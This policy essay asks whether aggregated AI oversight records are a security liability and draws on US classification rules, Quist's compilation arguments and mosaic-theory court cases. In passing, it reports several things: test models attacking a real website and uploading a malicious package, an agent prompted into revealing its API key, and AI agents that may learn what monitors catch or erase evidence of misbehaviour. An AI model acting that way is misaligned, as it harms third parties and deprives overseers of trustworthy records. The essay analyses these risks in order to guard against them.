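# Aggregated Oversight Data as a Security Liability for Frontier AI Developers

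## The records that oversight produces and the argument for guarding them

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best in existence. Overseeing such a company means checking how dangerous its models are and whether it keeps its safety commitments. Oversight data are the records produced by everyone who does this work: evaluation results, monitoring logs, capability assessments, interpretability findings and risk reports.

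Some of the records describe how to get harmful help out of a model, and others how a company trains its models. The worry is that these records in aggregate, held or read together, may give attackers or competitors something that no single record would. If so, a central archive of oversight data is a security liability, and a steady stream of harmless-looking publications may be one too.

Developers do much of the checking themselves, but outside bodies do some of it. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce that began as the US AI Safety Institute.

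### Five kinds of record

An evaluation is a test of a model under set conditions. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a format that appears in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. The evaluation result records whether it did, but the file behind that result can hold much more, including the evaluators' notes. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators fine-tune it, build software around it and try to break its safeguards. Their notes on a successful attempt can show someone else how to repeat it.

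A monitoring log is a record of what models did, in tests or in everyday use. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for test runs in which its models had reached real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Hardly any of the transcripts can have mattered individually, but Anthropic had to search them all to find the few that did, so overseers have their own reasons to aggregate logs.

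A capability assessment is a judgement about what AI systems can do, based on evaluation results and other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at that company. Assessors often compare a model with a threshold the developer set in advance. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such thresholds.

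Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations instead of its answers. A typical finding would be that a certain pattern of internal activity appears whenever the model is about to refuse a request. A safety researcher could use that pattern to check how robust the refusals are, but someone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could try to suppress the pattern.

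A risk report draws on all the other kinds of oversight record. In it, a developer describes the dangers it sees in its models and the evidence for its conclusions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that its model Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases, and that the company's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability. The report also includes a redacted incident. Outside reviewers can see more than the public does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered an earlier report from February, drew on five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

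### Who holds copies

The developer holds nearly all of the records, while an outside evaluator holds what developers have given it and the results of its own tests. In an update on its security, METR (2026) sorted its data into four categories. The two least sensitive are published material and, above it, unpublished results on public models. The third covers outputs from private models and hidden chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer and that developers often keep from users. The most sensitive covers model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Because METR works with several competing developers, it can hold a combination of data that none of them could assemble alone.

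Government institutes are in a similar position. The AI Security Institute describes its information as "extremely sensitive" on two grounds, and many records are sensitive on both. Information about how to elicit harmful capabilities or remove safeguards is security-sensitive because keeping it secret protects the public from attackers. Information from early access to an unreleased product is commercially sensitive, since secrecy protects the company from its competitors.

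Regulators and courts hold fewer records, though sometimes fuller ones. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give unredacted reports to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A court can acquire records when a lawsuit forces a company to produce them. The number of holders is also growing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators, and that it was in early talks with several more organisations.

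### Two dangers and several adversaries

An adversary can obtain aggregated safety information by combining separately published pieces (assembly from releases) or by taking a collection that the holder has already put together (breach of a store). People who discuss the risk often have one of these in mind but propose a remedy for the other. Redacting a public report makes assembly harder but does not protect the store. Splitting a database in two may limit a breach, but anyone can still read what the company has published on its website.

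Outsiders can piece together confidential information from very small details. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against easy slips such as confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If an outsider knows that METR is testing an unreleased model from one of three companies, truthful denials about two of them identify the third. METR therefore gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which company made the model. The document also warns against putting sensitive words in calendar entries, which room-booking displays may show to passers-by.

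Evidence about breaches comes from two incidents involving METR's own systems. In March 2026 an attacker found an application on a researcher's personal server whose login had been silently disabled by a flaw. The attacker prompted an AI agent there to reveal its API key, the credential that lets software use a developer's models, and ran up about $600,000 of usage on public models over three weeks. In May a second group probed METR's public systems. During that period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer would have allowed an outsider to query unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to contain only material on non-sensitive models, but it accidentally included some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that no attacker accessed sensitive information in either incident, and called both near-misses.

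These cases show two ways a data store can be exposed, through a personal server and through a misfiled batch of transcripts. They are weaker evidence that anyone sought oversight data. The March attacker took computing credit, and METR heard that the May group appeared to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models.

Besides criminals of this sort, potential adversaries include states and rival developers. States have more patience and better tools than criminals, and eleven of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements* include measures to protect model weights from theft. A state that stole the weights would have less need for records about them, though it could still use the records to decide which model to steal. Rival developers want training methods, research directions and evidence of what works. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most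 informative in its November assessment, with the stated aim of removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". States and rival developers are both potential proliferators, actors that acquire or spread the ability to build or run frontier models.

Insiders already have legitimate access to some of the records, so defenses against outside attackers do little to stop them. METR therefore lets only the researchers on a given evaluation see that model's outputs, and those researchers keep their code in a separate secret copy. This also limits the damage from an outside breach.

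The last potential adversary is an AI agent inside the company. An agent that could read the monitoring records might learn which kinds of misbehaviour the monitors catch, and one that could edit the records might erase the evidence. In October 2026 METR argued that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore treat observability tools, the software that lets people see what agents are doing, as security-critical. Keeping the records secret protects against an agent reading them, but preventing edits requires tamper-proof records, which is a different engineering problem.

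### The argument in five premises

The case for treating aggregated oversight data as a liability needs five premises:

1. Added value: the aggregate reveals something that its parts do not. A compiler may have selected the items that matter, or judged what they mean, or shown that nothing is missing.
2. Unavailability: the adversary could not get the same thing elsewhere at similar cost.
3. Usefulness: the aggregate helps the adversary do harm.
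4. Exposure: centralising the records raises the expected loss.
5. Net cost: withholding the records costs oversight less than it saves.

This argument is a reconstruction, though writers on AI have argued for parts of it, mostly in passing. Anthropic's update on evaluators asserts the usefulness premise when it says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it "could be useful to malicious actors". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which argues for more transparency, concedes that "transparency does sometimes trade off against security". Brundage and colleagues come closest to the net cost premise. They hold that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and that expert auditors with secure access can check a company without publishing them. The exposure premise underlies METR's silos and may also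 explain why the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives secure evaluation infrastructure its own heading.

These statements are all claims that some information is sensitive, which hardly anyone disputes. None of them covers whether a collection is more sensitive than the items in it. Governments have more experience with the idea that it can be, since they sometimes classify compilations of unclassified items.

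Let *p* be the probability that an adversary obtains the aggregate over some period, and *H* the harm the adversary could then do beyond what was already possible. The expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the adversary could get the same information elsewhere, or could do nothing with it, *H* is close to zero and the size of *p* hardly matters. Withholding the aggregate is worthwhile only if it lowers *p* × *H* by more than *C*, the damage that withholding does to oversight.

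*H* counts only harm beyond what was possible anyway. Developers already apply the same test to their models. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help toward a known threat relative to the tools available in 2021, so one that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not qualify. Similarly, a leaked evaluation result adds little to *H* if an attacker with an ordinary account could run the same test on the released model.

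The premises also matter to different degrees for the two dangers. Assembly from releases depends entirely on added value, because each piece is public and supposedly harmless. A breach can be harmful without it, since a thief who takes a hundred separately dangerous files has gained a great deal even if no file helps explain any other. The exposure premise is about stores of data. For assembly, the corresponding premise is that each further publication brings outsiders closer to the whole picture, which can be true even when nobody has centralised anything.

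### The case against secrecy

Those who want more disclosure answer that secrecy about risk evidence is itself dangerous. If outsiders cannot see why a company believes its model is safe, they cannot find mistakes in its reasoning, and a mistake about a sufficiently capable model could do far more damage than a leaked report. In the notation, *C* includes the expected harm from every hazard that an outsider would have caught.

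Brundage and colleagues, who accept a good deal of confidentiality, argue that public information rarely lets a reader tell the precise conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld negative findings. Access to private records can change a reviewer's conclusion. After seeing the private version of Anthropic's August report and other non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

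Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* warned that a company could put a model capable of generating bioweapons on the market without the public or politicians knowing. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A framework describes the company's method, but not what the company found when it applied it.

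In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR draws on the organization's experience with its Frontier Risk Report. Evaluators had to explain in advance how each piece of information they hoped to publish bore on the risk of misaligned AI. They could ask about hazards they had already thought of, but could not ask open questions such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. When METR could finally discuss the material with more people, considerations came up that the small team had missed.

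Cotra is attracted to an alternative from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposes a deal between the United States and China that would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see. She grants that this would nearly wipe out very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead. Even this plan would keep model weights and customer data protected, so the dispute is over how much else to protect. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Carly Tryens would settle this by giving auditors deep access under technical controls. She complains that current rules demand secure audits but say little about how to achieve them.

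Cotra's account also complicates the case for secrecy, because the rules that kept four rival companies' evidence from the public gathered it in one place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could each redact what they had shared. For the months this took, only a tiny group at METR could see all the information going into the report.

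## When a collection of harmless items is classified

Security officials in the United States have disagreed for decades about whether to classify a document in which every item is unclassified on its own. They disagree about the added value premise.

Classified information is information that the government has marked as needing protection for reasons of national security. Congress has left most of the rules to presidents, who have set them by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The current rules are in Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order has three levels, which depend on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure:

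- Confidential: damage to the national security
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

Only officials with original classification authority can decide that information should become classified. They must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. At least three could cover facts about AI models: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of certain systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

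### The rule in section 1.7(e)

Section 1.7(e) of the order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not. This association must itself meet the usual standards for classification. For example, one unclassified record might list the staff of a weapons laboratory, and another might list recent visitors to a shipyard. Neither list shows a link between the two sites, but a document that matched the names would, and it could reveal that the laboratory was designing a weapon for ships.

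The regulations that implement the order, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), specify who decides whether a combination of items is classified. Agencies keep classification guides that list what is secret in a given programme. If a guide already covers the combination, staff apply the marking it prescribes. If the combination reveals something new, they must refer it to an official with original classification authority. That official need not write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to justify the decision in writing if someone challenges it.

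Under the Department of Defense's current guidance, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), officials should not classify data merely because a large amount of it is in one place, unless they can explain the damage that disclosure would do. The compilation must reveal something that the individual items do not. Guidance on compilations must also specify what is classified, at what level and for how long.

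The manual requires less for controlled unclassified information, a lower tier that the government restricts but does not classify. It bars the public release of unclassified classification guides and lets officials treat them as controlled because their contents in aggregate may identify critical information. This applies to all such guides, and no one has to name a particular association among their contents.

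### Quist's argument for protecting the pieces

In *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the K-25 nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a detailed case against classifying compilations. Officials disagreed at the time about whether the order in force, signed by Ronald Reagan in 1982, allowed the practice at all. Quist argued that if the government does not protect the individual items, an adversary can collect them and make the same compilation. Classifying the government's copy would then cost money without keeping anything secret, and would make classification less credible to the people who have to respect it.

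Quist defined a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing materials, gathered from many sources into one document. He treated associations separately. In an association, an ordinary fact becomes secret because of its context, as when the use of a common material in a particular weapon reveals how the weapon works. Hardly anyone doubted that this could happen, but Quist disputed that gathering items together could make them secret without such an association.

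Quist relied mainly on what classification officers call the keystone principle. The Department of Energy's version forbids dividing classified information so finely that all the components, including their context, are unclassified. Quist compared a secret to a picture cut into puzzle pieces. If all the pieces are public, anyone can rebuild the picture, so at least one key piece has to stay secret. If every piece really is unclassified, then assembling them cannot reveal a secret. Quist therefore proposed that compilations of unclassified items should stay unclassified unless the compiler has added substantive information.

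Quist argued that when a compilation seems to reveal a secret, someone earlier failed to classify one of its pieces. The Defense Department had sometimes classified lists of unclassified project titles because the lists revealed trends in secret research. Quist replied that if the trends were secret, the department should have classified enough of the titles to hide them. He suspected that the error came from a habit of marking documents paragraph by paragraph. A reviewer who judges each paragraph in isolation can miss the connections between them, and then has to justify classifying the whole compilation to correct the mistake.

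Quist and section 1.7(e) both require a collection to reveal something new before it can be secret. Quist would then protect the piece that gives the secret away, while the order allows officials to protect the collection and leave the pieces public. Protecting only the collection can work against a breach of a data store if outsiders have no practical way to get the pieces. It does little against assembly from releases, because the adversary already has the pieces. Section 1.7(e) in effect tests the added value premise but not unavailability, so a compilation can meet both its conditions even if any patient reader could reproduce it.

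The Defense Department's manual partly fills this gap with a list of questions for officials deciding what to classify. One is whether classification could protect the information effectively, and for how long. Another is whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence", which suggests that the department expects adversaries to automate aggregation.

### What a compiler can add

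In Quist's sense, a compilation has no added value if a clerk could make it. His examples are a map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between cities, and a list of an agency's report titles for one year. Such documents are convenient, but they contain nothing that isn't in their sources.

An expert compiler can add information by selecting items, as in a technical handbook that includes only the reliable measurements, or by commenting on them, as in a review article that explains which results to trust. Quist would classify such a compilation only if the added information is secret in itself or its association with the older material is secret.

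The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, had identified two further possibilities. In guidance that Quist quotes, it treats compilations of unclassified information as generally unclassified, but recognizes that a compilation's completeness may be secret, and so may its status as an official evaluation. Completeness matters because readers who know that nothing was left out can also learn from what is absent. An attacker with a list of four weaknesses in a reactor's defenses knows where to look, and one who also knows that the list is complete has no reason to look anywhere else. Official status matters because an outsider who had guessed the same four weaknesses could not otherwise be sure that the people with access to the reactor agreed.

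These two factors are hard to reconcile with Quist's own advice about adversaries. He held that officials should always assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows everything published about it. Such a reader could often make the same selection as an expert from public sources, so the expert's selection would reveal little. Expert judgement adds most to a collection when the expert has seen material that outsiders cannot. Completeness and official endorsement are harder to reproduce because they depend on access as well as skill.

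Quist also considered an exception for compilations that take substantial effort to assemble. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could obtain by well-known methods, to make the adversary use its own resources to get it. The Manhattan Project used fifteen person-years as a guideline for what counted as a substantial amount of work. One could similarly argue that a compilation that took years to assemble should be secret even if every item in it is public.

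Quist rejected this comparison because producing scientific data takes expertise, while the compilations in question need only clerical labour. He found the same distinction in commercial law. A combination of well-known industrial processes can be a trade secret if it is unique and gives a competitive advantage, but the effort of arranging public information does not make it a trade secret. Most American courts took a similar view of copyright in compilations.

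This argument is weaker than the one from the keystone principle. It shows that an effort exception would be inconsistent with other rules, but saving fifteen person-years helps an adversary whether the work was clerical or scientific. A labour-saving compilation can therefore meet the unavailability premise, which depends partly on how much work it takes to obtain the information. The better reason to discount effort now is that software has made clerical compilation much less work. If an AI agent can collect and sort public documents in a day, keeping the finished collection secret delays an adversary by about a day.

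### Adding up the damage

Quist also made an argument from arithmetic. Since the levels of classification correspond to levels of damage, he gave each level a number on an arbitrary scale:

| Level of one item | Damage if released |
|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0 |
| Confidential | 1 |
| Secret | 100 |
| Top Secret | 10,000 |

Each unclassified item counts as zero damage, so a compilation of them also counts as zero and should be unclassified, however many it contains. A hundred different Confidential items add up to 100, the damage done by one Secret item, and a hundred different Secret items equal one Top Secret item. The items have to reveal different things, because a hundred passwords to the same computer would do little more damage than one.

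The first sum is valid only if damage is additive, meaning that the damage from releasing several items together equals the total of what each would do alone. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code and locks permanently after ten wrong guesses. Someone who knows only the first three digits, or only the last three, has a thousand possibilities left and so a 1% chance of opening it. Adding the two chances gives 2%, but someone who knows both halves is certain to open it.

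Quist would reply that, under the keystone principle, at least one half of the code should have been secret. That is sensible advice, but it means the arithmetic does not independently support his rule. The zeros are correct only if officials have already checked every combination and classified the dangerous pieces. The damage from releasing one half of the code also depends on whether the other half is public, so no fixed number can describe it.

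Another problem is that unclassified information can be harmful. Officials classify information only when they can reasonably expect damage, and must leave doubtful cases unclassified. Suppose that each of a thousand unclassified items has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling some harm. No sensible official would classify any of them alone, but the chance that at least one enables harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

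Quist conceded part of this in a footnote. If officials weigh the risks of releasing each item against its benefits, the risks may add up while the benefits overlap. For example, ten reports might each have a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, but all teach the public the same lesson. Each would pass the test alone, but releasing all ten would carry a risk of 10 for a benefit of 3, so it would be better to publish just one. Quist thought his other arguments still held, and they may, since this point is no reason to classify a compilation of reports that are already public. But it is a reason for officials to count only the *new* benefit when deciding on each further release.

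The footnote matters for AI developers, who do weigh risks against benefits when they publish. It describes how an aggregate can be worse than its parts without any hidden association between them. Section 1.7(e) does not cover that case, because the ten reports together reveal nothing new. A reviewer who looked only for revealing combinations would also miss it.

The second sum, in which a hundred Confidential items make a Secret, seemed sound to Quist in theory, but he recommended against adopting it. Damage is hard to quantify, and the choice of 100 over 10 or some other ratio is a matter of policy. He thought officials could live with those difficulties, but he saw a worse practical problem. At the Department of Energy, staff with an "L" clearance could see Confidential nuclear information but needed a "Q" clearance to see Secret nuclear information. Under the proposed rule, an L-cleared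 employee who read one report with 60 Confidential items and another with 50 different ones would know 110, and so would hold Secret information without the clearance for it. Quist asked whether the security department should then request a Q clearance for the employee or penalize whoever supplied the second report.

Federal regulations require a document to be marked at the level of its most sensitive portion. The Defense Department's manual allows a higher level when items are combined, but it describes classification by compilation as depending on whether the combination reveals something new, so a large quantity of Confidential material would not be enough to raise the level.

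The problem Quist raises applies to labels that restrict what people can do with information they know, and less to the protection of a building or a server. In a 1950 letter, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, told a contractor to give files of Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could calculate Top Secret information from them. Quist considered this improper. But the objection that an adversary could assemble the pieces anyway does not apply here, because the pieces were themselves secret. A stronger lock on the archive would have cost less than reclassifying every document in it, and would have directly addressed the risk of a break-in.

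### How many missile silos make a secret?

In his references, Quist mentions a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith in a journal for classification managers. Suppose the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 together are secret. What is the classification of 23 locations? What about 498, or 499?

Here the silos are interchangeable, so no particular one is essential. A 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin, which Quist also quotes, addressed a similar problem with production and shipping records that were each trivial but together revealed significant totals. The commission's solution was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. If *k* locations out of 500 are enough to do damage, the government can publish at most *k* − 1 and must protect at least 501 − *k*. If *k* is 400, it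 must protect at least 101 silos, but it doesn't matter which.

This shows that Quist's approach can work even without a natural key piece, but someone still has to choose *k*. The harm probably rises gradually as more locations become known, in which case any cut-off is a policy decision like the ratio of 100 between Confidential and Secret. The choice also has to come before the releases, because to an official who judges each silo separately, one more location will never seem to matter much, and the official may approve all 500.

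### Four lawsuits over lists

Quist discussed four cases in which someone asked for a compilation under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. In two cases, the disputed document was a catalogue. The Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins listed reports on military research, and their indexes contained unclassified titles, including those of some classified reports. The department issued the indexes as unclassified for several years, then began classifying them on the theory that they revealed the direction of research.

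In *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976), a district court ordered the department to release every unclassified entry in the index. Because the order covered all the titles, the department released the whole document. The judge did not rule on whether a compilation of unclassified titles could be secret. The outcome fits Quist's rule, but it is weak evidence that the court accepted his reasons.

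The bulletins were at issue in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987). The appeals court accepted that compilations could be classified, though it described this as classification in context, which Quist regarded as a matter of association. It sent the case back to the district court to resolve questions of fact, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. That question bears on the unavailability premise. By the time the district court reconsidered the case, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that omitted some of the information. The requesters argued that this proved the department could separate the sensitive parts of the old issues, but the court refused to order their release.

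*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) concerned a list of two series of policy memoranda written since January 1969. The government argued that even the unclassified titles, seen in full, would let a foreign analyst work out which issues worried the president and how the administration responded to events. The court upheld the secrecy of the list but left open a future request for an existing document with the titles edited and in "scrambled" order. Quist inferred that the dates and sequence were the added information. If so, the case supports section 1.7(e) well, because a government official could say exactly what the arrangement revealed, and a different arrangement might not have revealed it.

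The hardest case for Quist is *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). A newspaper reporter asked for four readiness ratings for each of the Army's 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings of a single unit were unclassified. The district court ordered their release, reasoning that different people could request the units one at a time. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt early and refused the requests. The appeals court reversed. It deferred to the Army's reading of its own regulation and to statements by three generals that the ratings had always been secret, and it accepted that the compilation had an "added factor" of sensitivity.

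Quist maintained that *Taylor* was consistent with his rule because of this added factor. Yet he found the argument for the factor unconvincing, since a reader could deduce the Army's overall combat potential from the ratings themselves. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if nobody added anything to the ratings, the court let the Army protect a mere compilation. The Army's conduct supports him better than the judgment does. Immediately after refusing the request, the Army changed the regulation to make the ratings of a single unit Confidential, as the keystone principle would have required all along.

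The courts in *Halperin* and *Taylor* relied partly on sworn predictions by officials, to which judges generally defer in national security cases. The decisions show that judges will sometimes accept the added value premise, but not that an adversary would have gained anything from the lists.

### A folder of evaluation records

The same tests can sort oversight data. For example, an evaluator might keep a folder on a model now on public sale, with some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and some alerts from the software that monitors the model.

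| Record in the folder | What it adds | What to protect |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scores on public tests that anyone can run | Convenience | Nothing |
| The dates of those tests, some from before the model's release | An association between the scores and the development schedule | The dates |
| 40 jailbreaks copied from published papers | Convenience | Nothing |
| Notes explaining why six of them work, based on private access to the model's filters | Expert judgement | The notes |
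| A statement that the team tried every method in its plan and only two succeeded | Completeness | The statement |
| A signed finding that the safeguards would stop novices but not experts | Official evaluation | The finding |
| A transcript in which the model gives working instructions for making a pathogen | Nothing, since it is dangerous alone | The transcript, from the day of the test |
| 10,000 minor monitoring alerts | A total that reveals how often the monitor reacts | Enough alerts to hide the total |

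Most of the danger in this folder comes from the notes, the statement, the finding and the transcript, which the evaluator could identify and store separately. Having the rest in one place is mostly a convenience to an attacker. Classifying the whole folder as sensitive would hide that difference and restrict 300 scores that outsiders could use to check the developer's claims.

The notes also show why private access matters more than expertise. Anyone with an account could learn which six of the forty jailbreaks worked by trying them all. An explanation based on the filters' internal design is much harder to reproduce, and might help an attacker devise a seventh.

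The dates and the alerts are the real compilation problems, because no single entry reveals much. For the dates, the evaluator could follow the suggestion in *Halperin* and publish the scores in scrambled order, without the dates. For the alerts, as with the missile silos, someone would have to decide in advance how many an outsider could safely see, and would need some evidence about how much can be inferred from a partial set.

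### When classification reaches a private developer

None of this makes an AI company's own records classified. Under Obama's order, information can be classified only if the United States government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. An evaluation that a developer runs for itself, on its own model and at its own expense, ordinarily meets none of these conditions, however dangerous the results. The company can keep the results secret under other laws.

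Government work can change that. If a contractor, licensee or grantee of an agency produces information that it believes should be classified, it must protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Companies that receive classified information under a classified contract come under a separate industrial security programme, described in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012). When a government body such as CAISI tests a model, it produces the results, so an official with the right authority could classify them if they met the other conditions. The case is harder when a company voluntarily gives an agency a copy of its own findings. The agency has a copy, but it did not produce the findings and cannot stop the company from publishing them.

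Nuclear information is an exception. Quist notes that the requirement of government ownership or control does not explicitly apply to Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for information about nuclear weapons and materials. A private test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might therefore produce classified records even without a government contract.

Even when the government controls the information, the order forbids officials to classify it to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or conceal violations of law. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Officials therefore cannot classify a developer's training methods just to keep them from rivals, though records of those methods might qualify if a foreign military could use them.

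These conditions may soon apply to more of the industry's records. A June 2026 presidential memorandum called for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026) and directed the agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. If companies do more testing under government contracts, more of their evaluation results will count as information produced for the government.

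## The mosaic theory in court and what it can show

The rules on compilations let officials protect a collection while leaving its pieces public. Under the mosaic theory, officials withhold a piece that is harmless by itself because an adversary might combine it with others. In Quist's terms, they claim to have found a key piece of the puzzle. American judges have heard this claim for half a century, and their decisions show what proof officials offer and how little courts have usually required.

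The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that judges could not review such classifications, but Congress changed the law the next year over President Ford's veto. Judges must now decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and may inspect the documents privately, while the agency has the burden of proof. But Schulhofer explains in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that a congressional committee added that judges should give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement, and that mosaic claims usually appear in those statements. The Act applies only to agencies, so it covers CAISI's records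 but not the ones Anthropic keeps for itself.

### From a CIA memoir to the detainees of 2001

Two early cases arose outside the Act. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, was planning a book about the agency. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court let the CIA review his writing and remove classified information he had learned on the job, unless it was already public. The court would not consider whether the information deserved its classification, partly because an item's importance can depend on many others that a judge would not know about. The CIA therefore did not have to describe any particular mosaic.

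In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their international messages. The agency refused to say whether it had acquired any, citing the state secrets privilege, which protects information that a senior official certifies as too sensitive to reveal in a lawsuit. The court accepted that even a yes or no could help foreign analysts work out whom and what the agency monitored, and it compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic. The court relied on sworn statements from officials, some of which the plaintiffs' lawyers could not see.

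A court extended the theory to Exemption 1 in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), after Morton Halperin, who had earlier sought the list of policy memoranda, asked how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the court acknowledged that there was no apparent way the amounts could endanger national security. It still let the CIA withhold them because, combined with "other small leads", they might help someone identify a covert transaction. The CIA did not have to say what the other leads were.

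*CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The CIA withheld the names of the researchers and of 21 institutions where they had worked. It relied on a different exemption, which covers information protected by another statute, in this case one that required the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources. The Supreme Court let the agency withhold the institutions' names too, because a reader who knew about the project could often deduce the researcher from the institution. If only one person at a university studied hypnosis, naming the university would identify that person. The Court required no evidence that anyone had made such a deduction and called the agency's judgements "worthy of great deference", but the inference was at least specific enough for a judge to follow.

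After the September 2001 attacks, the government used the theory more often. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes two of the resulting cases. In one of them, *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the Justice Department withhold information about hundreds of people it had detained after the attacks. The court relied on officials' sworn predictions of harm and thought it "unwise to undertake searching judicial review".

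The other case, *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), was about closing detainees' immigration hearings to the press and public. The appeals court reasoned that evidence presented at a hearing could teach terrorists how to avoid detection, and that missing evidence could reveal what investigators had not yet discovered. But every hearing includes some facts and leaves out others, so this argument would justify closing any hearing. Another appeals court rejected the same policy that year in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, partly because it could see no limit to the government's reasoning.

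### Pozen, Jaffer and the government's reply

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, made the first detailed study of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" as an account of how intelligence work combines scattered pieces of information, but objects to its use in court as unfalsifiable, open to abuse and overbreadth, and in tension with the Act's text and purpose. Pozen therefore wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, which would mean departing from precedent.

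A mosaic claim is unfalsifiable if nothing a requester could produce would count against it. Halperin could not show that the legal fees were harmless in combination with other leads, because nobody had told him what those leads were. The theory is also in tension with the Act, which requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If parts that look harmless are dangerous when combined with other information, there may be nothing left to release.

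Some of Schulhofer's examples show how far courts can stretch the theory. Courts accepted mosaic arguments for withholding the CIA's total budget for 1947 and intelligence briefings from Lyndon Johnson's presidency. In another case, the CIA argued that all its information from public sources was exempt because a reviewer picking out the harmless items might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. The court agreed, though that argument is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for deferring to officials, which is that they can see dangers that judges cannot.

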